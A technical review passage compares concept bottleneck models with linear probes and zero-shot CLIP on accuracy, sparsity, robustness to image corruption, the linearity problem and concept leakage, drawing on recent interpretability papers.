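The basic comparison is between a CBM and a linear probe that use the same frozen encoder and the same labelled training images. Zero-shot classification is a useful second baseline, especially when labels are scarce, because most recent CBMs use text and a linear probe does not. The number of concepts per decision also matters because a CBM that sums thousands of contributions is hardly easier to interpret than the probe.

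Many published comparisons don't meet these conditions. The CBMs compared in *AnyBottle* (2026) each use a different encoder and concept source by default, and the paper warns that their accuracies are not comparable. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) report 92.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for their best model, against 86.8% for LaBo and 65.1% for Label-free CBM. But they built their model on Perception Encoder, a recent image encoder, and took the other two figures from papers that used older CLIP encoders. On the full ImageNet, their model scored 81.6%, below LaBo's 84.0%, even with the newer encoder.

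Smaller mismatches remain when the encoder is nominally the same. Gong and colleagues took their linear-probe figures from the LaBo paper, which used CLIP's embedding before its final projection into the space shared with text, while their own PCBM-ReD uses the embedding after it. Linear-probe accuracy also varies between papers. For CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder on the CUB birds, Gong and colleagues report 72.1%, while Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, report 67.4%. That difference is larger than most of the differences between methods, so only gaps measured within one paper are very informative.

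### Results with full training data

Gong and colleagues tested PCBM-ReD with a large CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, on 11 tasks, including classifying everyday objects, bird species, skin lesions and satellite photographs. Its average accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 87.4% for the linear probe and 85.7% for LaBo. It was slightly more accurate than the probe on ImageNet and birds, and furthest behind it on skin lesions (81.4% against 83.2%), which general-purpose language models may not describe in the right terms. PCBM-ReD classifies a version of CLIP's embedding rebuilt from text embeddings, so the small average gap mainly shows that the reconstruction keeps the information needed for classification.

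The gap is larger in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, which adds one concept layer to CLIP's image encoder and another to its text encoder. Both layers score the same concepts. To score a class, the model multiplies the image's score for each concept by the class name's score for that concept, then adds the five largest products. With ViT-L/14 and a vocabulary generated for each dataset, its accuracy averaged 3.94 points below a linear probe's over seven datasets. The gap was 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on ImageNet and 9.5 on birds.

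Zhao and colleagues compared nine CBMs with a linear probe on the ResNet-50 encoder, using the same training and test images for all of them. Their own model, PS-CBM, lets related classes share concepts. It beat the probe on all 11 datasets, by 0.3 points on food and 4.5 on aircraft. The average over the datasets is 78.4% for PS-CBM and 76.3% for the probe. The other eight CBMs average between 70.6% and 76.3%. (These averages come from the paper's results for each dataset, which do not agree with all of its printed averages.)

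It is odd that a CBM should beat the probe at all. In most of these designs the concept scores are a linear function of the embedding, $\hat{c} = W_C z$, and the final classifier is linear too, with weights $W_F$. The class scores are then

$$s = W_F (W_C z) + b = (W_F W_C)\, z + b ,$$

which is itself a linear classifier on the embedding $z$. Such a CBM cannot compute anything that a linear probe could not, so any advantage has to come from training.

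PS-CBM is trained with information from a second and probably stronger CLIP encoder, ViT-B/16, while the probe is trained only on ResNet-50 embeddings and class labels. PS-CBM's training labels mark a concept as present in an image if the concept belongs to the image's class and ViT-B/16 gives the concept and the image a high enough similarity score. A probe trained with the same extra information would be a fairer baseline.

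The lead was also much smaller in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026), where PS-CBM reached 74.2% and the linear probe 73.8% in one comparison on the ResNet-50 encoder. Ten of the 13 CBMs in that comparison were less accurate than the probe. The paper's own model was the most accurate, at 76.5%, but its training also adjusts the last stage of the encoder, which the probe leaves frozen.

### The encoder and the source of the concept scores

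Most papers choose the classifier's image encoder together with the VLM that scores concepts on the training images to produce the concept layer's targets. Tapli and colleagues separated these two choices in CBM-Suite, a framework that can combine any encoder with any VLM. CBM-Suite also puts a non-linear step inside the concept layer, so the two sets of weights no longer multiply into a single linear classifier. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that this step lowers accuracy.

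Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, recovered some of the lost accuracy. The CBM's final classifier learned to match both the correct labels and the class scores of a linear probe already trained on the same encoder. With a ResNet-50 encoder and a VLM called SAIL, this raised accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet from 82.3% to 85.5%. The probe reached 91.3%, so distillation closed about a third of the gap. On Places365, the dataset of scenes, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 35.4%, which closed about an eighth of the gap to the probe's 47.3%.

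Changing the VLM helped more. The next table gives accuracies on the 100-class ImageNet for four encoders, each combined with four VLMs.

| Image encoder | Linear probe | CBM with SAIL | CBM with FLAIR | CBM with CLIP | CBM with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 85.6% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| Franca | 94.1% | 88.4% | 90.1% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
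| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 96.1% |

The CBM is 0.4 to 1.2 points less accurate than the probe when the scores come from SigLIP, and 3.0 to 5.7 points less accurate when they come from SAIL. The encoder is the same within each row, so most of the large gap in the distillation experiment came from SAIL's scores. If Tapli and colleagues had tried only one VLM, the concept layer would have been blamed for that gap. However, a VLM whose scores give higher accuracy is not necessarily better at recognising the concepts. Tapli and colleagues also want distilled models tested for leakage.

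The choice of encoder affects accuracy at least as much as the concept layer does. Moving from ResNet-50 to Perception Encoder raises the linear probe's accuracy by 5.3 points. The CBM built on Perception Encoder and SigLIP is more accurate than the linear probes on all three other encoders, so comparing it with any of those probes would wrongly suggest that concepts improve accuracy.

### The cost of a poor vocabulary

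The largest losses occur when the vocabulary does not suit the task. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* tests zero-shot transfer by training Multimodal CBM once on about 12 million captioned web images, using SpLiCE's general list of 15,000 concepts, and then applying it to datasets it had not trained on. The model averaged 9.84 points below zero-shot CLIP. The gap was only 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, but 16.9 on pet breeds and 26.0 on birds, where the model reached 36.3% and CLIP 62.3%. The paper attributes part of the gap on birds to a vocabulary with too few of the attributes that distinguish species.

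The gap to the linear probe was 9.5 points when the concepts were written for birds and the training images were bird photographs. The two settings differ in both training images and concepts, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the concept vocabulary.

In experiments with LaBo, Yang and colleagues kept the encoder and training images fixed and varied the number of phrases per class. Average accuracy over 11 datasets was 79.0% with one phrase per class, 83.8% with five and 85.7% with 50, compared with 87.4% for the linear probe. Having enough phrases mattered much more than choosing them well, since 50 phrases picked at random from GPT-3's output gave 85.1%.

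CompDL, which preceded LaBo, applies a linear layer to CLIP's similarities with human-designed class descriptions. On birds, with a smaller CLIP encoder, CompDL reached 52.6% accuracy, LaBo 71.8% and the probe 75.5%. Both models base every prediction on text similarities, but CompDL scored 22.9 points below the probe and LaBo 3.7 points below.

The method of computing the scores can also reduce accuracy. When Gong and colleagues replaced PCBM-ReD's sparse sum with plain CLIP similarities, accuracy fell clearly. It also fell when they took the concepts from a different encoder than the one used for classification, which suggests that a vocabulary can suit one encoder better than another.

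### One labelled image per class

LaBo's best-known result is its accuracy when trained with very few labels. With one labelled image per class, it averaged 63.4% over the 11 datasets, compared with 51.7% for a linear probe, though the lead shrank quickly as images were added. Yang and colleagues presented the one-image result as evidence that an interpretable model could be more accurate than an opaque one.

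| Labelled images per class | LaBo | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 51.7% |
| 2 | 68.1% | 65.1% |
| 4 | 72.1% | 72.3% |
| 8 | 76.2% | 77.4% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 81.5% |
| All | 85.7% | 87.4% |

The main comparison did not include zero-shot CLIP, which needs no labelled images. Gong and colleagues later tested it on the same 11 datasets with a ViT-L/14 encoder and found an average accuracy of 69.7%, higher than LaBo's with one or two labelled images per class.

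The linear probe was a weak baseline because it started with no information about the class names. LaBo's training starts from weights that link each class to the phrases GPT-3 wrote about it. Even with randomly chosen phrases, LaBo reached 59.2% from one image per class, well above the probe. A linear probe can also start from text. *BayesAdapter* (2024) describes CLAP, a probe whose initial weights are the text embeddings of the class names, so it classifies like zero-shot CLIP before any training.

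LaBo still outperforms a probe that ignores text, but this advantage no longer supports the case for concepts. It shows that text helps when labels are scarce, and a classifier can use text without a concept layer. PCBM-ReD, which also starts from the embeddings of the class names, beat LaBo by an average of 5.0 points in few-shot tests.

### Accuracy with five concepts per class

Most of the comparisons so far don't limit how many concepts each model can use. The ranking changes when the models are held to the same number of effective concepts (NEC), a measure that Srivastava and colleagues introduced. NEC is often set to five, meaning an average of five non-zero weights per class. The table shows results on CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder. The unrestricted accuracies come from Zhao and colleagues, and those at an NEC of five come from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. LM4CV is another CBM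 that takes its concepts from a language model.

| Model | ImageNet, unrestricted | ImageNet, five concepts | Birds, unrestricted | Birds, five concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 72.1% | 24.3% | 66.8% | 42.0% |
| LM4CV | 69.6% | 3.8% | 65.6% | 3.6% |
| Label-free CBM | 67.5% | 52.9% | 58.6% | 31.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 65.7% | 59.7% | 68.0% | 60.4% |
| Multimodal CBM | – | 70.5% | – | 58.8% |
| Linear probe | 72.6% | – | 67.4% | – |

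Among the first four models, LaBo is the most accurate on ImageNet and VLG-CBM the least when the number of concepts is not limited. With five concepts per class, VLG-CBM is the most accurate, and LaBo's accuracy falls by 48 points, a loss of two thirds. Training may have differed between the two papers, which could explain a difference of a few points but not a drop that large.

LaBo's explanations show why its accuracy falls so much. For one bird photograph in the paper by Zhao and colleagues, the five largest contributions to LaBo's prediction added up to about 0.05, or about 1% of the class score, and the remaining concepts contributed 4.12. For the same photograph, the top five concepts of PS-CBM and VLG-CBM accounted for essentially all of each model's score.

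Multimodal CBM has some extra freedom in this test because it selects the five largest products separately for each image, whereas a model with five non-zero weights per class uses the same five concepts for that class on every image. This may account for part of Multimodal CBM's 11-point lead over VLG-CBM on ImageNet. On birds, VLG-CBM is slightly ahead.

Sparsity can lower accuracy even when the concept scores preserve all the information in the image embedding. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) trained a Label-free CBM with 4,589 concepts on a CLIP encoder whose embedding has 512 numbers. That many linear scores would normally preserve everything in the embedding, so a final classifier free to use them all could match any linear probe. The sparse classifier kept about 1% of its weights, or roughly 46 concepts per class, and reached 75.5% on ImageNet,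 against 79.7% for a linear probe. Most of the four-point gap is therefore probably due to the sparsity penalty and the training procedure. In another experiment in the paper, making the penalty ten times heavier lowered the accuracy of DCBM, which uses image crops as concepts, from 69.8% to 48.6% with the same encoder and number of concepts.

Zhao and colleagues prefer a measure that penalises the size of the whole vocabulary. Their concept-efficient accuracy divides the ordinary accuracy by a factor that grows with the number of concepts $m$:

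$$\text{CEA} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{(\log_k m)^{0.25}} .$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could give every class a different combination, which is 8 for 200 species. The metric penalizes large vocabularies only mildly. It divides a model's accuracy by 1.44 if the model has 8,192 concepts and by 1.32 if it has 545, so a vocabulary 15 times as large lowers the score by about 9%. Zhao and colleagues object that NEC requires changes to training, which their metric does not. But a small vocabulary does not guarantee a short explanation, because a model can use all 545 of its concepts in every prediction.

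### Corrupted images

Zhang and colleagues also tested how CBMs behave when image quality drops. They built DCBM, Label-free CBM and Post-hoc CBM on one frozen CLIP encoder, ViT-B/16, and trained all three on clean images from ImageNet and CUB. At test time they ran each image through the same model once clean and once corrupted. Four of the ten corruptions, motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog, came from a standard benchmark. The other six imitate sensor faults and obstructions, such as dead pixels, lost scan lines, droplets on the lens and a large patch covering part of the view. Each corruption has five levels of severity.

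The table gives accuracy on clean images and average accuracy over the ten corruptions at the middle severity. It also shows how much accuracy on corrupted images improved after Zhang and colleagues removed the least stable concepts.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | Gain | Birds, clean | Birds, corrupted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | +1.3 | 75.8% | 35.1% | +9.5 |
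| Label-free CBM | 75.5% | 53.2% | +1.1 | 75.1% | 39.7% | +3.2 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0% | 49.7% | +0.7 | 77.7% | 50.8% | +1.8 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3% | 50.7% | – | 55.4% | 41.0% | – |
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | – | 81.4% | 59.1% | – |

The linear probe beat every CBM on both datasets, with and without corruption. On corrupted images, zero-shot CLIP also beat two of the three CBMs on each dataset. Post-hoc CBM was the most accurate CBM on bird images, both clean and corrupted, with only 112 concepts. It learned them from human attribute labels, while Label-free CBM used 329 concepts from GPT-3 and DCBM used 1,024 clusters of image crops.

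Comparing how much accuracy each model lost under corruption helps to separate the concept layer's sensitivity to corruption from the encoder's. On ImageNet, the probe lost 23.0 points and the three CBMs lost 22.3 to 24.7, so the concept layer made little difference. On birds, the concept layer increased the loss considerably, from 22.3 points for the probe to 26.9 for Post-hoc CBM, 35.4 for Label-free CBM and 40.7 for DCBM.

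The explanations changed even more than the predictions. At the highest severity on ImageNet, the embeddings of an image's clean and corrupted versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.72. The highest-scoring concept changed in 82 to 91% of images, depending on the model, and on average fewer than two of the top five concepts stayed the same. Accuracy fell to between 27% and 35%. On the bird images, the similarity was 0.73, the top concept changed in 89 to 100% of images, and accuracy fell to between 16% and 29%.

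Zhang and colleagues interpret this as an embedding that keeps its direction while the concepts are shuffled, which somewhat overstates the contrast. A similarity of 0.72 is an angle of 44 degrees, and all CLIP image embeddings share a common component, so even unrelated photographs can have fairly similar embeddings. With thousands of concepts, counting changes in the top concept is also a strict test, because a switch between near-synonyms counts as a change.

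Part of the reshuffling occurs because each score is divided by its standard deviation over clean training images before the final classifier. If a score barely varies between clean images, its standard deviation is tiny, so the division turns a small shift into a large one. This effect is most extreme in DCBM, which first passes its 2,048 scores through softmax, making them nearly equal. For a photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo, randomly deleting pixels lowered the top concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The standard deviation was 0.00003, so the concept fell from 4.4 standard deviations above its mean to 1.6, and the model changed its answer to "American egret".

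A monitoring system could easily miss this if it checked only the overall size of DCBM's list of scores, which changed by less than 0.1% even at the highest severity. A check on the order of the concepts would detect it. However, the order can change without changing the predicted class. Motion blur reordered the concepts for the same cockatoo, but their contributions still added up to the right answer, so the user would see a correct prediction with different reasons.

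Zhang and colleagues measured each concept's shift $d_k$ by averaging the absolute change in its score over images, corruptions and severities. Most concepts shifted little, and a minority shifted two to three times as much. DCBM's stable concepts were mostly large, sharp crops of whole objects, and its unstable ones were thin, blurry slivers. The researchers then deleted the least stable concepts and retrained the final classifier on clean images. For the results in the table, they kept 59 to 78% of the concepts on ImageNet and 25 to 75% on birds. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.5 points, except for Post-hoc CBM on birds, which lost 1.6 points. Random subsets of the same size never beat the full model on corrupted images, so the gain from pruning came from which concepts were kept.

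The gain doesn't depend on knowing the exact corruption in advance. When the researchers left one corruption out of the calculation of $d_k$ and tested on that one, the pruned models still beat the full ones. The method needs corrupted copies of training images to rank the concepts and choose how many to keep. Even with these copies, which the linear probe did not have, the best pruned CBM remained 2.4 points below the probe on corrupted ImageNet images and 6.5 below on birds. All these results come from one encoder and artificial corruptions, so real camera faults may affect the models differently.

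Another remedy is to adjust the model after deployment. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that updates the concept vectors and the prediction layers using unlabelled images from the new setting. This raised accuracy by 15.15% on average, to about the level of classification without concepts. The updated concepts also matched the new images better, but if the vectors keep changing, the one labelled "yellow belly" may come to represent something else.

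## Whether the prediction depends on the named concepts

The main reason to accept lower accuracy from a CBM is that its explanation is part of its computation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) made an influential case for such models. An explanation of a black box is usually a second model that approximates the first. Rudin argues that the approximation can't be perfect, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that matches the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. If people can follow the original model directly, they don't need a second model that may differ from it.

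A model can also match another model's predictions and still be wrong about how they are produced. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its outputs, found that race mattered in their model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, and COMPAS may not depend on race beyond that correlation.

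This argument is weaker against the decompositions of a linear classifier described earlier, which reproduce the class score exactly as long as they list the remainder. It is also incomplete as a defence of CBMs. Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules about age and number of past crimes, both of which a clerk can check against a file. A CBM's final classifier may be as easy to follow as those rules, but its inputs, such as "yellow belly: 0.9", are a neural network's predictions rather than recorded facts about the bird.

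*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) separates three requirements for an interpretable model. The model must use each concept as the user does, its output must depend only on the concepts, and the rule that combines them must be simple enough for the user to follow. The structure of a CBM guarantees only the second requirement, with the concepts represented by their scores. Any change to the embedding that leaves every concept score the same must also leave the class scores the same. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) also treats this dependence and the soundness of the names as separate conditions. A model can satisfy the dependence condition even if its concepts are meaningless.

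### Two linear layers that act as one

In many recent CBMs, the concept layer's weights $W_C$ and the final classifier's weights $W_F$ multiply into a single matrix, $W = W_F W_C$, applied to the embedding. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem.

How far the concept layer restricts $W$ depends on its rank, the number of independent directions it measures. Let the embedding have $d$ numbers. If $W_C$ has rank $d$, which takes at least $d$ concepts, then some matrix $W_C^{+}$ undoes it, so that $W_C^{+} W_C$ is the identity. For a linear probe with any weights $V$, setting $W_F = V W_C^{+}$ gives

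$$W_F W_C = V W_C^{+} W_C = V .$$

The CBM can therefore reproduce every possible linear probe, whatever its concepts are.

An embedding (2, 1) and class weights (1, −1) give a class score of 2 − 1 = 1. Suppose we add a layer of two meaningless concepts, the sum of the embedding's two numbers and their difference. The concept scores are 3 and 1, and a final classifier with weights (0, 1) again gives 1. The class score stays the same for every embedding, because both the original weights and the new classifier compute the difference.

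With too few concepts, the layer restricts the model. If "sum" is the only concept, the embeddings (2, 1) and (1, 2) both score 3, and no final classifier can tell them apart, although their original class scores are 1 and −1. Limiting the number of non-zero weights can have the same effect. Suppose the second concept is twice the embedding's first number plus its second, instead of the difference. The concept scores for (2, 1) are now 3 and 5, and the weights −3 and 2 recover the class score, since −9 + 10 = 1. A classifier allowed only one non-zero weight could not recover it. The layer also matters if the designer fixes $W_F$ in advance, for example by computing it from text.

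A CBM may need fewer than $d$ concepts to match a linear probe. If the embeddings of a dataset all lie in a flat $r$-dimensional subspace, $r$ independent scores are enough.

Full rank also means that any classifier on the embedding meets the dependence requirement, because any change to the embedding changes at least one concept score. *The Standard Interpretable Model* tests this requirement numerically by checking whether the directions that change the class scores lie within the span of the directions that change the concept scores. At full rank that span is the whole embedding space, so even a CBM with random concepts would get a perfect result.

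### Random strings and random directions

Tapli and colleagues tested whether predictions depend on the named concepts by training a CBM on the 100-class version of ImageNet with 2,500 random strings, such as "gsankm", as its concepts. The VLM SAIL scored the strings on the training images as it would score real concepts, and a linear concept layer on a ResNet-50 encoder learned to reproduce the scores. This CBM was more than 85% accurate, as was one whose concepts came from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. The same kind of model reached 88.0% with concepts that GPT-3 wrote for these classes, and the linear probe reached 91.3%. Relevant concepts therefore added at most about three percentage points.

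A person who saw "gsankm" in an explanation would know that something was wrong. If the list contained "curved beak" instead, and the score had just as little to do with beaks, they couldn't detect the problem from the explanation or the accuracy.

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) used random directions in the embedding space instead of text. They took the projections onto these directions as concept scores and trained only the final classifier, with the usual sparsity penalty. They tested this on birds, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes. Accuracy rose with the number of directions, approaching that of a classifier with no concept layer. CBMs with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than those with the same number of random directions. A linear decoder could also reconstruct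 the embeddings from the random scores, with less error as the number of directions grew.

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma helps to explain why. Take $n$ points and a tolerance $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. A suitably scaled random projection $P$ to a number of dimensions on the order of $\log n / \epsilon^2$ will, with high probability, satisfy

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\lVert u - v \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Pu - Pv \rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\epsilon)\,\lVert u - v \rVert^2$$

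for every pair of points $u$ and $v$. Images with similar embeddings keep similar scores, and images far apart stay far apart, so a classifier can still separate the classes. The required number of directions grows only with the logarithm of the number of points.

The lemma applies to a fixed set of points, such as the training images. To cover new images, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version for smooth curved surfaces, assuming that a network's embeddings lie close to a low-dimensional surface. The number of random directions needed then grows in proportion to the dimension of that surface, and only logarithmically with the number of entries in the embedding. For a flat $r$-dimensional subspace, they prove that $r$ random scores recover each embedding exactly, so a final classifier can reproduce the original classifier. Real embeddings fit these assumptions only approximately. The lemma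 also doesn't imply that a classifier with only a few weights will work.

### Checking a vocabulary before training

Since accuracy cannot reveal a useless vocabulary, Tapli and colleagues propose a check that needs no trained CBM. A VLM scores every concept on each image, and they standardise the scores and keep the 100 highest. Softmax turns these into shares $p_j$ that add up to 1, and the measure is their entropy,

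$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{100} p_j \log p_j ,$$

averaged over the images. The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 respond equally. A second version averages the scores within each class first. The table gives the first version for two of the four VLMs they tried.

| Dataset | VLM | Relevant concepts | Roman law | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
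| ImageNet, 100 classes | SAIL | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | CLIP | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.555 |
| Birds | SAIL | 4.305 | 4.491 | 4.553 |
| Birds | CLIP | 4.456 | 4.422 | 4.542 |
| Places365 | SAIL | 3.077 | 4.505 | 4.566 |
| Places365 | CLIP | 4.482 | 4.472 | 4.557 |

With SAIL on ImageNet, the relevant vocabulary behaves as if about 39 concepts responded equally ($e^{3.66}$), compared with 90 for Roman law. With CLIP the two vocabularies score the same, and on birds and scenes Roman law scores slightly better. These figures show a clear separation only for SAIL, although Tapli and colleagues describe it as clear for all the VLMs. CLIP and SigLIP gave much more accurate CBMs than SAIL in their tests, so the measure works best with a VLM that a designer would have less reason to use.

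They also tried using the measure to filter a list that was three quarters bird attributes and one quarter random strings, removing whichever concept lowered the entropy most. Only 17.9% of the removed concepts were random strings. They report 13.7% for random removal, which is puzzling because it should average about 25% on such a list. The measure could catch a badly mismatched vocabulary, but it tests the list and the VLM, not how a trained model uses the concepts.

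### Measuring leakage

Concept scores can carry class information even when the concepts are meaningless random strings. Leakage can also occur when a concept is real and its detector is accurate. Suppose three equally common species all have yellow bellies, and a model always scores "yellow belly" at 0.91 for the first, 0.94 for the second and 0.97 for the third. All three scores correctly indicate "present", with a concept loss below 0.1 each time, but they also identify the species.

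Mutual information measures this leakage in bits. The entropy $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about $A$, and the mutual information $I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$ is the amount by which knowing $B$ reduces it. Knowing only that the belly is yellow leaves $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of uncertainty among the three species. The score removes all of this uncertainty, so 1.58 bits have leaked.

According to Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, leakage of this kind follows from how CBMs are trained. The concept loss rewards a score $Z_j$ for containing its concept $C_j$, which makes $I(Z_j; C_j)$ large, but nothing penalises the score for containing other information too. In the worst case, one score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the concept loss. The class loss, meanwhile, rewards any extra information that helps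 to tell classes apart. A real bottleneck would also need

$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) = 0 ,$$

so that once the true value of the concept is known, the image $X$ says nothing more about the score.

Requiring a concept's score to depend only on its true label is very strict. If a branch hides half of a bird, a model might reasonably score "yellow belly" at 0.6. That score counts as leakage because it also depends on the image, although most readers would want it to reflect the uncertainty. The requirement suits concepts that are plainly present or absent better than ones that an image shows only partly.

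To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withhold some known attributes from the concept layer and test whether the scores reveal them anyway. One small network predicts a hidden attribute $N$ from the true concepts $C$, and another predicts it from the concepts and the scores $Z$ together. The uncertainty reduction ratio (URR) is the improvement as a share of the initial uncertainty:

$$\text{URR} = \frac{H(N \mid C) - H(N \mid C, Z)}{H(N)} .$$

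The next table gives class accuracy and URR as percentages on three datasets. ARCBM is a CBM that passes yes-or-no concepts to the final classifier, and MCBM, the researchers' own model, penalises leakage.

| Model | Shapes3D accuracy | URR | CIFAR-10 accuracy | URR | Birds accuracy | URR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concept layer | 100.0 | 45.5 | 72.1 | 19.8 | 77.4 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary CBM | 100.0 | 18.1 | 73.8 | 18.5 | 77.6 | 3.8 |
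| ARCBM | 29.7 | 18.4 | 68.9 | 18.2 | 75.5 | 3.9 |
| MCBM, weak penalty | 100.0 | 2.5 | 72.4 | 18.0 | 78.3 | 3.4 |
| MCBM, strong penalty | 30.1 | 0.0 | 70.5 | 17.6 | 73.5 | 2.4 |

The clearest evidence of leakage comes from Shapes3D, where the task was to name an object's shape but the concept layer covered only its colour and size, which are almost unrelated to shape. A model using only those concepts would do little better than guessing among four shapes, but the CBM was right every time, so its accuracy must have come from leakage. On photographs, adding a concept layer barely changed the URR. The low URR values for birds do not prove that those scores are free of leakage, because the concepts in the layer may already predict most of the hidden attributes.

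The URR can also miss the leakage that matters most. On Shapes3D, the MCBM with a weak penalty has a URR of only 2.5% but still identifies the shape perfectly. The URR did not detect that the shape had leaked because the hidden attributes in that test were the colours of the floor and walls.

Other measures disagree with one another too. Schmalwasser and colleagues applied two published leakage indices to their synthetic data, where one set of concept detectors made no errors. The perfect detectors leaked most by the first index, at 0.56, compared with 0.41 to 0.49 for three less accurate sets. They were among the least leaky by the second index, which uses mutual information, but all the values were close to 0.004. Accurate concept scores can evidently still leak, and a low value on one index is not strong evidence that there is no leakage.

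### Yes-or-no concepts

The most direct remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the final classifier receives it. In the example of the three yellow-bellied species, 0.91, 0.94 and 0.97 all become 1, and the classifier can no longer tell the species apart. This explains why ARCBM's accuracy on Shapes3D falls to 29.7%. Its URR hardly changes, because Almudévar and colleagues measure it on the numbers before rounding. Any unrounded scores shown to a reader are therefore still contaminated.

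On natural images, ARCBM was less accurate than the ordinary CBM, by 4.9 points on CIFAR-10, 2.1 on birds and 1.2 on a dataset of animals. A related model that also accounts for links between concepts was 11.5 points less accurate than the ordinary CBM on CIFAR-10 but 0.7 points more accurate on the animals. Almudévar and colleagues argue that lower accuracy should not count against such models if it results from using less information outside the concepts. Their argument is convincing for Shapes3D, where the concepts could not support the predictions. In other cases, rounding may also discard legitimate uncertainty about a concept.

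Rounding concept scores to yes or no limits the information in each score, but many rounded scores can still carry a lot of information together. Ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 species its own code. Even a score along a random direction in the embedding space, once rounded, shows which side of a plane the image's embedding is on, and thousands of such scores describe the embedding in detail. Rounding therefore protects best against predictions that rely on information other than the named concepts when the concept vocabulary is small and the concept detectors are trained without class labels.

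### Few concepts per decision

Random strings work as concepts because a classifier can combine many weak scores into a strong one. Limiting each class to a few concepts prevents this. Suppose an embedding has 512 dimensions and every direction in it matters equally. Of 4,500 random directions, the five best aligned with a class's weight vector would account for only about 12% of its squared length, so a classifier restricted to five of them could not come close to reproducing a linear probe. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, so random directions may do somewhat better in practice.

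A short list also helps the reader. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. But a short list can lower accuracy, much more in some models than in others. In the accuracy comparison, a limit of five concepts per class reduced ImageNet accuracy by 48 points for LaBo but only 6 for VLG-CBM.

The sparsity limit does not change what each remaining score contains. If a unit called "red crest" has learned to detect one species of woodpecker, a classifier needs only that unit to recognise the species. Sparsity would make the explanation shorter and more convincing, but no more accurate.

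### A non-linear concept encoder

Tapli and colleagues made the concept layer non-linear by putting a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, between two linear layers. This lowered accuracy with relevant concepts from 88.0% to 82.3%, or from 90.4% to 85.6% with distillation. The choice of vocabulary now made a large difference, since replacing the relevant concepts with random strings reduced accuracy by about 25 points.

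They conclude that the ReLU forces predictions to pass through the concepts. The algebra supports a weaker claim. Write $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z)$ for the output of the encoder's first layer, leaving out offsets. The concept scores are $W_2 h$, and the class scores are

$$s = W_F W_2 h + b .$$

The last two matrices still multiply into one, so the model is now a linear classifier on $h$ instead of the embedding $z$. With enough independent concepts, it can be any linear classifier on $h$.

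The change is in how the encoder learns $h$, which it does by reproducing the VLM's concept scores before the class labels are used. If those scores are for random strings, $h$ probably keeps less of the information that separates the classes. This would explain both the 25-point drop and why the model is still right more than half the time, compared with 1% for random guessing among 100 classes.

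The ReLU removes the collapse onto the original embedding but not the leakage. A non-linear encoder can encode extra information in a score at least as easily as a linear one can. The original CBMs of 2020 had deep non-linear encoders, as did the models that Almudévar and colleagues found to leak.

### Penalising leakage during training

The MCBM limits how much the concept scores reveal beyond whether each concept is present, rather than restricting the final classifier. It adds a penalty, with an adjustable weight, for the distance between each score and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Pulling the yellow-belly score of every yellow-bellied bird towards 3 shrinks the differences that would reveal the species. The model also adds random noise to the scores during training, which makes small differences hard to use.

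In the table above, the strong penalty removed all measured leakage on Shapes3D. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points compared with an ordinary CBM and reduced the URR only from 18.5% to 17.6%. On birds it lowered accuracy by 4.1 points and reduced the URR from 3.8% to 2.4%. The MCBM therefore still leaked information on both photograph datasets, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely on varied images.

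Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise class information directly. Their model, f-CBM, takes an image together with a text, or a text alone. They measure how much more the predicted score $\hat{c}_i$ reveals about the class $y$ than the labelled concept $c_i$ does:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max(0,\, \Delta_i)}{H(y)}, \qquad \Delta_i = I(y; \hat{c}_i) - I(y; c_i) .$$

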